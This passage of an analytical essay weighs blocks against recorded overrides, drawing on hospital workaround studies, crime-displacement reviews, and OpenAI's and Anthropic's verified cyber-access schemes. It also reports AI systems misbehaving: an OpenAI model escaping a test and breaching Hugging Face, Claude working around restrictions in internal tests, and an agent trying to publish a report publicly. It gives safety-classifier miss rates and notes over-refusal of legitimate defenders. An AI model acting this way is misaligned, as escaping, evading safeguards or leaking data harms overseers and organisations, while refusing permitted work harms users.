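An earlier, smaller study offers one explanation of why conscientious people stop complying. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies and concluded that people weigh each rule's burdens and benefits, both to themselves and to the organisation. Their willingness to comply works like a budget that every rule draws on. *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a slide deck on the idea, adds that the perceived burden matters more than the measurable one, and that it builds up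 from one task to the next.

Infosecurity Magazine's *The user is not the enemy* compares this to airport security, which is a much greater burden after a night flight with small children than in an empty airport after a good night's sleep. The point at which people stop complying also depends on how visible the monitoring is and how consistently the employer applies sanctions. Staff may therefore comply more if they know that someone reads the log. But passwords, updates and training courses will already have used up some of their patience before they meet an AI restriction.

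Seventeen interviews are enough to suggest this idea but not to measure anyone's budget. *Comply or die is dead* examined 126 employees' reasons for not complying and also found a conflict between security and productive work. It probably drew on some of the same interviews as the shadow security study, so it is only weak confirmation.

### Nurses who could override, but often did something else

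Hospitals offer a better test of a recorded override, because some gave nurses one and researchers watched what the nurses did. In a barcode system, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine before giving it. The computer warns her if they don't match the prescription. She can override the warning, or go ahead without a scan, by choosing or typing a reason, and the system logs it.

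Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and read a month of override logs from four of the hospitals. Nurses overrode the barcode system for 10.3% of the medicines they recorded.

Many of the logged reasons helped to explain why nurses overrode the scans. Of 6,035 overrides of the patient scan, 3,631 (60%) happened because the wristband was missing or its barcode was unreadable. A hospital can fix that without retraining or punishing any nurse. Nurses attributed other overrides to broken scanners and flat batteries, and one group of hospitals eventually replaced the batteries in all its machines. The reasons for overriding the medicine scan were less useful. In about three quarters of those entries, nurses recorded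 only that the barcode would not scan, not whether the label or the scanner was at fault.

The system also seems to have prevented mistakes. In one later year, nurses at the four hospitals apparently responded to 23,828 warnings, or nearly four for every thousand scans, by switching to a different medicine or patient instead of overriding.

However, nurses did more than override. Koppel and colleagues identified 15 types of workaround, such as skipping a check or recording a medicine as given before the patient had swallowed it. They list the override logs as evidence for only three of the 15, and they found most of the others by watching and talking to staff. Although nurses could always use a recorded override, many workarounds left no sign in the log that anything was wrong.

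People probably used workarounds because the official route, including the override, often took longer. Koppel and colleagues linked slow or awkward scanning procedures to 14 of the 15 workarounds. They found no malice behind any of them, and recommended that following a policy almost always be easier than getting round it.

Passwords produce similar behaviour. For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, Koppel, Smith and colleagues interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers and spoke to 19 people who manage or secure hospital computers. They concluded that workarounds were the norm, that most went unnoticed, and that staff often taught them to newcomers as correct practice. They didn't count how often each workaround occurred, so "the norm" is their judgement rather than a measured rate.

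Their examples show how a firm rule can make a record false. One hospital required a doctor's digital thumbprint on every death certificate, but its reader could recognise only one doctor's thumbs. So that doctor signed all the certificates, no matter who had treated the patient. Another system would not let clinicians finish a session for certain patients without ordering a blood thinner, even if the patient was already on one. Those clinicians had to order a second dose, which could have killed the patient, then log in again to cancel it.

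### The case for letting people override

These studies provide the best argument for recorded overrides. Instead of stopping or waiting for approval, a legitimate user who meets a block may do the task by an unlogged route that is less safe than the one the organisation closed. If the organisation lets her override the limit and records it, it finds out who did what and, with luck, why, and can then correct the rule.

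If the security engineer's employer blocks all requests for exploits, she might use a personal account to describe the unrepaired flaw to a different chatbot. Her employer would then have no record of the request, and another company would have a description of the flaw.

Punishing people who do this is rarely practical. Kirlappos and colleagues point out that when most staff break a rule, there are too many for the organisation to discipline. Widespread rule-breaking also makes real attacks harder to see, because an intruder using a borrowed login looks like staff who do the same.

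Workarounds do benefit users by saving them time. In the earlier example of 10,000 attempts, each of the 9,900 legitimate users lost 20 units under a block. If a third of them got round it and lost only 5 units doing so, they would each save 15, or 49,500 in total. The workarounds therefore weaken the case for the block only if each one does more than 15 units of harm on average. Copying a harmless file to a memory stick probably does less than that, but sending a stranger the details of an unrepaired flaw could do far more.

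The argument also depends on what alternatives people have. An override keeps the engineer inside the system only if it takes less effort than opening another chatbot, so a long form could be almost as likely as a block to drive her away. Where people have no practical way around a block, it doesn't create hidden workarounds. The doctors at Cleveland Clinic are probably an example, because they couldn't send a blood sample to a rival laboratory. Kirlappos and colleagues accept that strict technical controls may prevent shadow security, but at the same time cause resentment.

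### Where legitimate users go after an AI refusal

A public AI provider is in a weaker position than the clinic's laboratory, because its users can turn to other models. Some of these are *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware, where no provider can refuse or record their requests.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports that in 2026 Matt Brown, a security consultant, said overcautious safeguards on cybersecurity work were encouraging him to invest in hardware and other models. He used an open-weight model to find hidden Bluetooth commands in a gas monitor attached to his own propane tank. An OpenAI engineer said that OpenAI's blocks on this kind of work were largely accidental and that the company was fixing them.

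Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had a more urgent reason to switch models. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to an opinion piece by Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, the cloud model that Hugging Face normally used refused to help investigate the break-in. Staff switched to an open-weight model, which delayed their response. Cisco Talos advises security teams to measure how often models refuse their requests and to keep a model available whose safeguards they control.

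These accounts show that capable professionals do leave after refusals, but not how many. Brown and Hugging Face had unusual skills and equipment. Cisco Talos says that an analyst whose request is refused usually goes back to doing the work by hand, which takes longer, rather than taking the request elsewhere.

When people like Brown leave, the provider can also misread its own figures. Suppose half of the 9,900 legitimate users in the example stop asking. The 100 harmful attempts then make up about 2% of the total instead of 1%, and the block appears easier to justify. But the block is no better at recognising misuse, and half of the legitimate users it used to inconvenience are now missing from the figures.

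Employees whose company blocks a chatbot can similarly use a personal account on their own phone. The interviews on shadow security took place years before chatbots became common at work, so they can't show how many people do this, although borrowed logins suggest that some would. To find out how many, a survey would have to compare similar staff with and without a block, or the same staff before and after one, because people also use personal accounts in companies that block nothing.

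Some users keep the same tool but switch off its protections, as with the standing permissions discussed earlier. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes another example, in which coding agents are confined to a *sandbox*, a closed-off area of the computer. When the sandbox blocks ordinary work, the software offers to run the command outside it, and repeated offers push people to turn the sandbox off altogether.

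### People who are determined to misuse the system

Legitimate users who get around a limit have usually tried the official route first, but a thief may never intend to use it. Most of what makes a recorded override unpleasant for the salesman doesn't apply to the thief.

In the earlier inequality, a thief with a throwaway account faces almost no expected sanction (*pS*) and little discomfort from explaining himself (*a*). The only deterrent left is the friction of overriding (*c*), which for a warning is one click. Under a block he has to find another route, which might take time, skill or the money to run a different model.

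Some experimental evidence suggests that a log does little to deter such people. Wilson and colleagues showed computer intruders a surveillance notice, and it made no difference to how often they broke in. But those intruders had already committed a crime when they saw the notice, and a thief who is still deciding whether to start could be easier to deter.

Stolen identities can also direct suspicion at an innocent person. In the hospital password study, Koppel and colleagues mention a technician who used a physician's PIN to create fake reports on patients. Anyone who relied on the log would have questioned the physician. This is a single case, but staff at the hospitals in that study shared passwords so freely that it would have been easy to repeat. Identity checks when someone opens an account make a throwaway identity harder to get, but they don't help much if the owner later lends out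 the password.

An override is also especially useful to someone who needs to succeed only once. Even if a provider reviewed every override and closed 90% of the misusers' accounts within a day, a thief who wanted an exploit would already have it.

A block that stops 90% of harmful requests gives the thief a 10% chance on his first attempt. If he can keep trying, and each attempt has the same independent chance, his chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

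1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If the provider records blocked attempts and closes the account after three, his chance falls to

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

A log that supports a block can therefore be useful against a determined person, even if he doesn't fear the log. These figures are illustrative, and a new account would give him three more attempts. But retrying is evidently common, since most of the people in Kireyev's study who wrote again after a refusal repeated or rephrased their request. Some of them presumably had good reasons, and the study doesn't show how many determined misusers eventually succeeded.

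It is harder to establish how much a block hinders a determined person. The best clues come from legitimate users. Brown's approach required suitable hardware, technical knowledge and extra configuration, and even Hugging Face, whose business is hosting models, lost time by switching. A less skilled thief might lose more, but delay usually matters less to him than to a company under attack. Much of the effort also comes at the start, so once a thief has set up his own model, he can make his next hundred requests with little extra trouble.

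Groups with money and staff would find that initial cost easiest to bear. Cisco Talos says that after providers banned state-sponsored attackers, they simply moved to models they ran themselves, but it gives no figures or examples. The claim is plausible, but the bans may also have stopped many amateurs, who wouldn't appear in reports about attackers if they gave up.

A log may also fail to deter AI agents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases with minimal real-world impact in which Claude mostly worked around restrictions instead of stopping, as Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* recounts. An agent can't lose a salary or go to prison. Training might make it respond to a notice that someone is watching, but a developer can't assume that it will. The record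 may still influence the people who run the agent, since they do have something to lose, but the agent itself needs limits that it can't lift.

### Does blocked misuse simply move?

A block would burden legitimate users and prevent nothing if everyone it stopped went elsewhere. Later reviews support Clarke's view that such displacement is limited in ordinary crime.

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a particular crime harder or riskier to commit. The evaluations contained 574 separate checks for side effects. In 26% of them, crime moved elsewhere, which is called *displacement*. In 27%, crime also fell at places or times that the measure didn't cover, which is called a *diffusion of benefits*. When crime moved, the increase elsewhere was usually smaller than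 the reduction the measure achieved.

The 26% is a share of checks, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the prevented crimes happened somewhere else. It is also rough. Two reviewers independently recorded whether each study contained evidence consistent with displacement, but according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, many of the studies were too weakly designed to establish whether crime had moved. Most didn't allow a comparison between the crime that moved and the crime prevented. The conclusion that displacement is usually smaller than the gain rests on only 13 of the studies.

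Evidence from policing supports the same conclusion. Guerette and Bowers left out targeted police operations. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) reviewed operations that concentrated on small areas and found that displacement was "far from inevitable" and that nearby areas were more likely to benefit than to suffer.

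Researchers may still be missing some displacement. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures* notes that few evaluations focus on unintended effects. Researchers can also count burglaries in the next street more easily than they can detect that a burglar has switched to fraud.

One might expect AI restrictions to cause more displacement than these reviews found, because trying another chatbot takes only seconds and the new one may have no record of the first one's refusal. A diffusion of benefits is also possible, if one refusal leads people to assume that every chatbot will refuse or that somebody has noticed them. Some of the people who phoned the helpline after Pornhub's warning feared that they had been noticed.

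How much misuse moves to other models when one blocks it probably depends on what people want and how good the alternatives are. The salesman could summarise a client list with almost any chatbot, so a block on one would do little unless his employer also controlled the others on his computer. A thief who needs an unusually difficult exploit might find that only a few models can write it, and if all their providers block him, he has no convenient alternative.

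Blocking a request because only the provider's own model can fulfil it becomes less useful as other models improve. Cisco Talos says open-weight models have already closed most of the gap in reasoning. If so, the provider should check regularly whether its model is still the only one that can fulfil the request, because the block will still burden legitimate users after its benefit has gone.

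## How do AI companies combine blocks with recorded exceptions?

OpenAI and Anthropic both block some cybersecurity requests by default and lift part of the block for people who have verified their identity. They forbid a few uses to everyone, and they monitor all users, including those they have let through. This kind of permission is a *verified exception*, which lets an identified person or organisation pass a block for a purpose they stated in advance. Unlike a recorded override, it needs someone else's approval first, which should help against a thief with a throwaway account.

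### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and now runs it as part of Daybreak, its set of security products.

Suppose the security engineer asks ChatGPT for a program that exploits a published flaw. Without special access, she may first encounter an automated filter. In OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), a similar request triggered a notice about a possible cybersecurity risk. The notice included advice to reword the request if the flag seemed wrong, or to apply for access. Rewording may help her, but a thief who triggered the filter would see the same advice.

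OpenAI's first filter, which sent flagged requests to a weaker model, often judged whole accounts. OpenAI said it planned to judge single requests in most cases, but it still restricts accounts in its API, which other companies use to build on its models. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a company whose traffic looks suspicious too often can temporarily lose access to the most capable models, apparently for seven days unless it appeals. If the company gives each user a separate identifier, OpenAI can cut off one person after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, everyone at the company may lose access, so companies have a good reason to use them.

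To get past the filter, the engineer has to apply. If she applies as an individual, she must be at least 18, have a paid plan and verify her identity. OpenAI also requires her to register a physical security key, a sign-in device that nobody can copy. A stolen password is then of little use, but she could still lend someone the key. If she applies through her employer, an administrator has to submit the application, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

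Approval comes in tiers. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards for defensive work, such as analysing malware or checking that a fix works. Daybreak Red is for organisations whose authorised work includes attacking systems to test them, and the most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs a further approval. OpenAI illustrated an earlier version of these tiers in May 2026 with two requests. The first was to write an exploit for a published flaw, which the standard model refused to do but the same model with trusted access did. The second was to try the exploit on a live website. The model with trusted access refused this too, and only the specialised model went ahead.

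The tiers differ greatly on the riskiest work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. Its predecessor had completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about persistent refusals.

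Blue made little difference because it removes the filters around the model, but the model's training still makes it refuse. The test shows that someone who passes the checks for Blue can still face a nearly complete block on advanced work. It doesn't show how much Blue helps with everyday defence, because OpenAI chose these requests for their difficulty.

Independent researchers can't get past that block with OpenAI's newest models. As of late November, OpenAI applied standard safeguards to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol even for Blue users, and it doesn't accept individual applications for Red. Individuals have to use an older model, such as GPT-6 Sol, to benefit from their Blue approval.

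After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular staff or projects, and in OpenAI's coding tool the engineer has to turn it on before making her request. Within the scope of her approval, she therefore faces something like an overridable limit, which she lifts deliberately. In the API, her choice is part of the request, so OpenAI receives it every time.

She also has to promise to test only systems she owns or has permission to test. OpenAI can check her passport much more easily than that permission, so her promise has the same weakness as a typed reason on a hospital form, except that OpenAI knows who made it.

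OpenAI also adjusts how much it blocks based on what it learns about an account. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says OpenAI trained the model to do this. The record can prevent misuse even by people who don't fear punishment, as long as they keep the same account. But an engineer whose past requests look suspicious could lose legitimate help, and *Path to Astra* gives no criteria for deciding which accounts are higher risk.

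Companies that want Daybreak's help without applying can hire an approved partner. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026) lists sixteen such partners, which run the models and give clients the results. Logging, monitoring and human oversight depend on the contract, so the records may differ considerably between clients.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

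Anthropic's scheme has a similar structure but firmer demands for data.

| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Blue, Red, and separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber | Defense, Red Team, Specialized |
| Open to individuals | Blue only | Defense only |
| Target for a decision | None published | Two days for Defense, two weeks for Red Team, none for Specialized |
| Keeping users' data | Approval doesn't change existing settings | Required, with some exemptions |
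| After a refusal | Another attempt in some cases; support staff can't reverse the result | A new application after seven days |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* puts confirming a vulnerability in the Defense tier and developing exploits in the Red Team tier. The engineer's request involves both, so she may not know which tier she needs. Specialized access is for testing systems such as power grids and transfers between banks, and Anthropic reviews applications for it with the US government.

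The higher tiers cap the number of people an organisation can include at 75 for Red Team and 25 for Specialized. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its cap, all of its workspaces lose their special access until it removes someone. This gives administrators a reason to include fewer people.

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, attacks that overload a service, extortion, physical damage and interference in elections. It also prohibits any request in which the user states a malicious intent.

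Approval remains conditional. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), a September email that its recipient published, warned that Anthropic would keep monitoring the account and could narrow or revoke access if the work went beyond what the applicant had described. The email, which dates from when the programme had a single tier, also linked to a form for reporting blocks on legitimate work. The approval covered one organisation's account, so an employee who switched to a personal workspace would face the usual blocks again.

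Anthropic at one point aimed to decide applications within two business days, but an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* allowed seven. The target for Defense is now two days again, while Red Team reviews are taking longer than their two-week target because of high demand. Applicants for a higher tier can use a lower one in the meantime if they already qualify for it.

Even a long wait can be a small burden for someone who needs access often, because she waits only once. Suppose that applying and waiting cost the engineer a working day, or 480 minutes, and that over the next year she makes 200 requests that the block would have stopped. The cost is then 480 / 200 = 2.4 minutes per request. In the earlier example, a block that cost each legitimate user a working day was worthwhile only if the average misuse did about 94,800 minutes' worth of harm. At 2.4 minutes, the break-even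 falls to

9,900 × (2.4 − 1) / 50 ≈ 277

or less than five hours of work. This assumes that every legitimate user comes back as often as she does and that the checks don't let in more thieves. A developer who needs one exploit a year bears the whole cost for a single request.

Members of the programme also give up some privacy. Anthropic requires them to let it keep their data to look for misuse, and by default its staff may review what its automated systems flag. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, doesn't yet support that review, so most of its customers can't join. Anthropic evidently regards review as a condition of the exception. However, organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for Anthropic's most capable models can keep that exemption for internal work, which leaves less of a record of what they do.

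Verification accounts for only some of the recording, because Anthropic's *API and data retention* requires data from Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to be kept for 30 days whether or not the user has joined the programme, unless Anthropic authorises an exemption. Anthropic records each time someone opens retained data in a log that reviewers can't alter. It deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. This partly meets the Korean lawyer's demand for a permanent record of reviewers' decisions, although the log shows only who opened a conversation and not what they decided about it.

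People who use Claude through another company can lose more privacy. Cursor, a coding tool, warns users in *Cyber Safeguards* that it can't honour their privacy settings for requests to a Claude model with the cyber safeguards off.

Some legitimate organisations may never get access, for reasons unrelated to how their staff behave. Anthropic considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

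### Complaints from defenders

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models often refused requests from many defenders in August. In September, OpenAI said it expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended.

In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in their own product. It found one that needed a one-line fix, but then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer refused to apply for an exception because it meant waiting, providing a passport or other identity document, accepting the data-retention terms, and possibly being turned down anyway. They used an open-weight model to fix the problem instead.

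Some of these objections are too strong, since Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense applications in two days and lets some organisations keep their retention exemptions. But Anthropic also says people don't need the programme to patch known issues in their own code. If the engineer asked only for that, the block was a false positive by Anthropic's own standard, and a faster application process would only have reduced the harm from the mistake.

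Verification can fail too. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reports passing OpenAI's identity check but still being told the account was ineligible. Anthropic had approved the same researcher immediately. OpenAI's staff replied that they could neither override nor explain the result, and that the scheme allowed no retries or appeals. A teammate was accepted after several tries on different devices. OpenAI now lets some applicants try again, but its support staff still can't reverse a decision.

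OpenAI has also admitted to a technical fault in its verification process. It corrected the fault, removed Daybreak Blue access from the people affected and invited them to reapply, without promising to restore access. The removals suggest that the fault had let some people skip a check, though OpenAI doesn't say so.

People who get approved without trouble seldom write about it, so these accounts can't show how common the problems are. But both companies acknowledge that they still sometimes block legitimate work by people they have approved.

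### How Claude Code returns a blocked action to the user

Claude Code's auto mode uses blocks and exceptions within a single session. The agent can read files and edit most files in its project folder without review, while a classifier checks most riskier actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. The developer sees a notification and can let the agent try again.

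The developer can clear a block by asking for the exact action, but according to Anthropic, "you can force-push" isn't specific enough. She has to name the branch that the agent may overwrite. Her permission then covers one action unless she says it is a standing one. This is stricter than the hospital form in Porto, where users could open file after file by choosing "urgent".

Permission can't override a hard deny, such as the rule against sending data to outsiders. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic says auto mode stopped the agent and asked the user what to do next.

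When repeated blocks pause auto mode, the developer can restart it by approving the action. Someone who may be tired of prompts can therefore allow, with one click, an action that the classifier has repeatedly refused. These prompts should be rarer than ordinary ones, so the developer may read them more carefully, but Anthropic hasn't published how often people approve them. If the agent is running unattended and can't ask anyone, the action stays blocked and the agent continues with other work.

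Anthropic has published error rates for an early version of the classifier, which works in two stages. A quick filter errs towards blocking, and a slower check then reviews whatever the filter flagged.

| Test | Error measured | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | Safe actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
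| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts mistaken blocks from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 actions, but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly applied the exception for actions the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to force-push. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. In later tests with artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

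A developer can see which actions the classifier has denied, but her employer doesn't automatically get a record of them. Anthropic lets organisations collect each denial with a small program of their own. An employer would have to set this up to learn from mistaken blocks or notice a developer who keeps retrying dangerous commands.

### Written reasons and firm boundaries

Employers can build a recorded override into their own data filters. According to Microsoft's documentation, Purview has a "block with override" setting that lets an employee share protected data after giving a business justification. The administrator can offer ready-made reasons, a box for the employee to write their own, or both. Judging by the hospital logs, reviewers will probably learn little from ready-made reasons. An employer can also block some data with no override. For example, it might allow justified exceptions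 for customer addresses but none for card numbers.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. The October 2026 version separates firm boundaries, which instructions can't change, from behaviour that they can. The changeable behaviour resembles an overridable limit, but the system doesn't have to interrupt the user or ask her for a reason. An ordinary instruction gives OpenAI much weaker evidence of a deliberate override than a Purview justification gives an employer.

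### When an insider overrides the rules

Restrictions on customers don't bind the staff who can change the model's instructions. On 14 May 2025, someone changed the instructions of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok then began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. xAI said that the change was unauthorised and broke its policies, and that whoever made it had bypassed its review process for such changes.

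That review was meant to be a hard block, since an employee needed someone else's approval, but at least one person could get past it. xAI announced that it would add checks to stop staff from changing the instructions without review, publish the instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

The first measure repairs the block, and the other two make it more likely that someone will notice if it fails again. Publishing the instructions may also deter staff, because outsiders can read the changes, but only if Grok actually uses the published version. xAI didn't name the person or say publicly what happened to them, so other employees of AI companies learned little about the likely penalty.

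### What the companies have published about results

Most of the published figures measure how models respond in tests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to its system card, OpenAI generated prompts for such tests by attacking earlier models, which puts those models at a disadvantage. Daybreak Red's 95% completion rate is also ambiguous, because a high rate helps defenders but also helps any thief who gets through the checks.

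Neither company appears to have published how many people apply, how many it turns down, how many legitimate requests it blocks or how many approved users it catches misusing their access. Both should have some of this information, because they process the applications and collect reports of mistaken blocks. Without it, outsiders can't tell how much requiring verification for exceptions hinders defenders, or whether it stops more misuse than recorded overrides would.

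Even a count of misuse by approved users would be hard to interpret. If a company approved 10,000 people and later removed 10 for misuse, it might have approved very few people who would misuse the system, or it might have failed to notice most of them. It could learn more by hiring testers to apply under false pretences and counting how many it approves and how many of those its monitoring catches.
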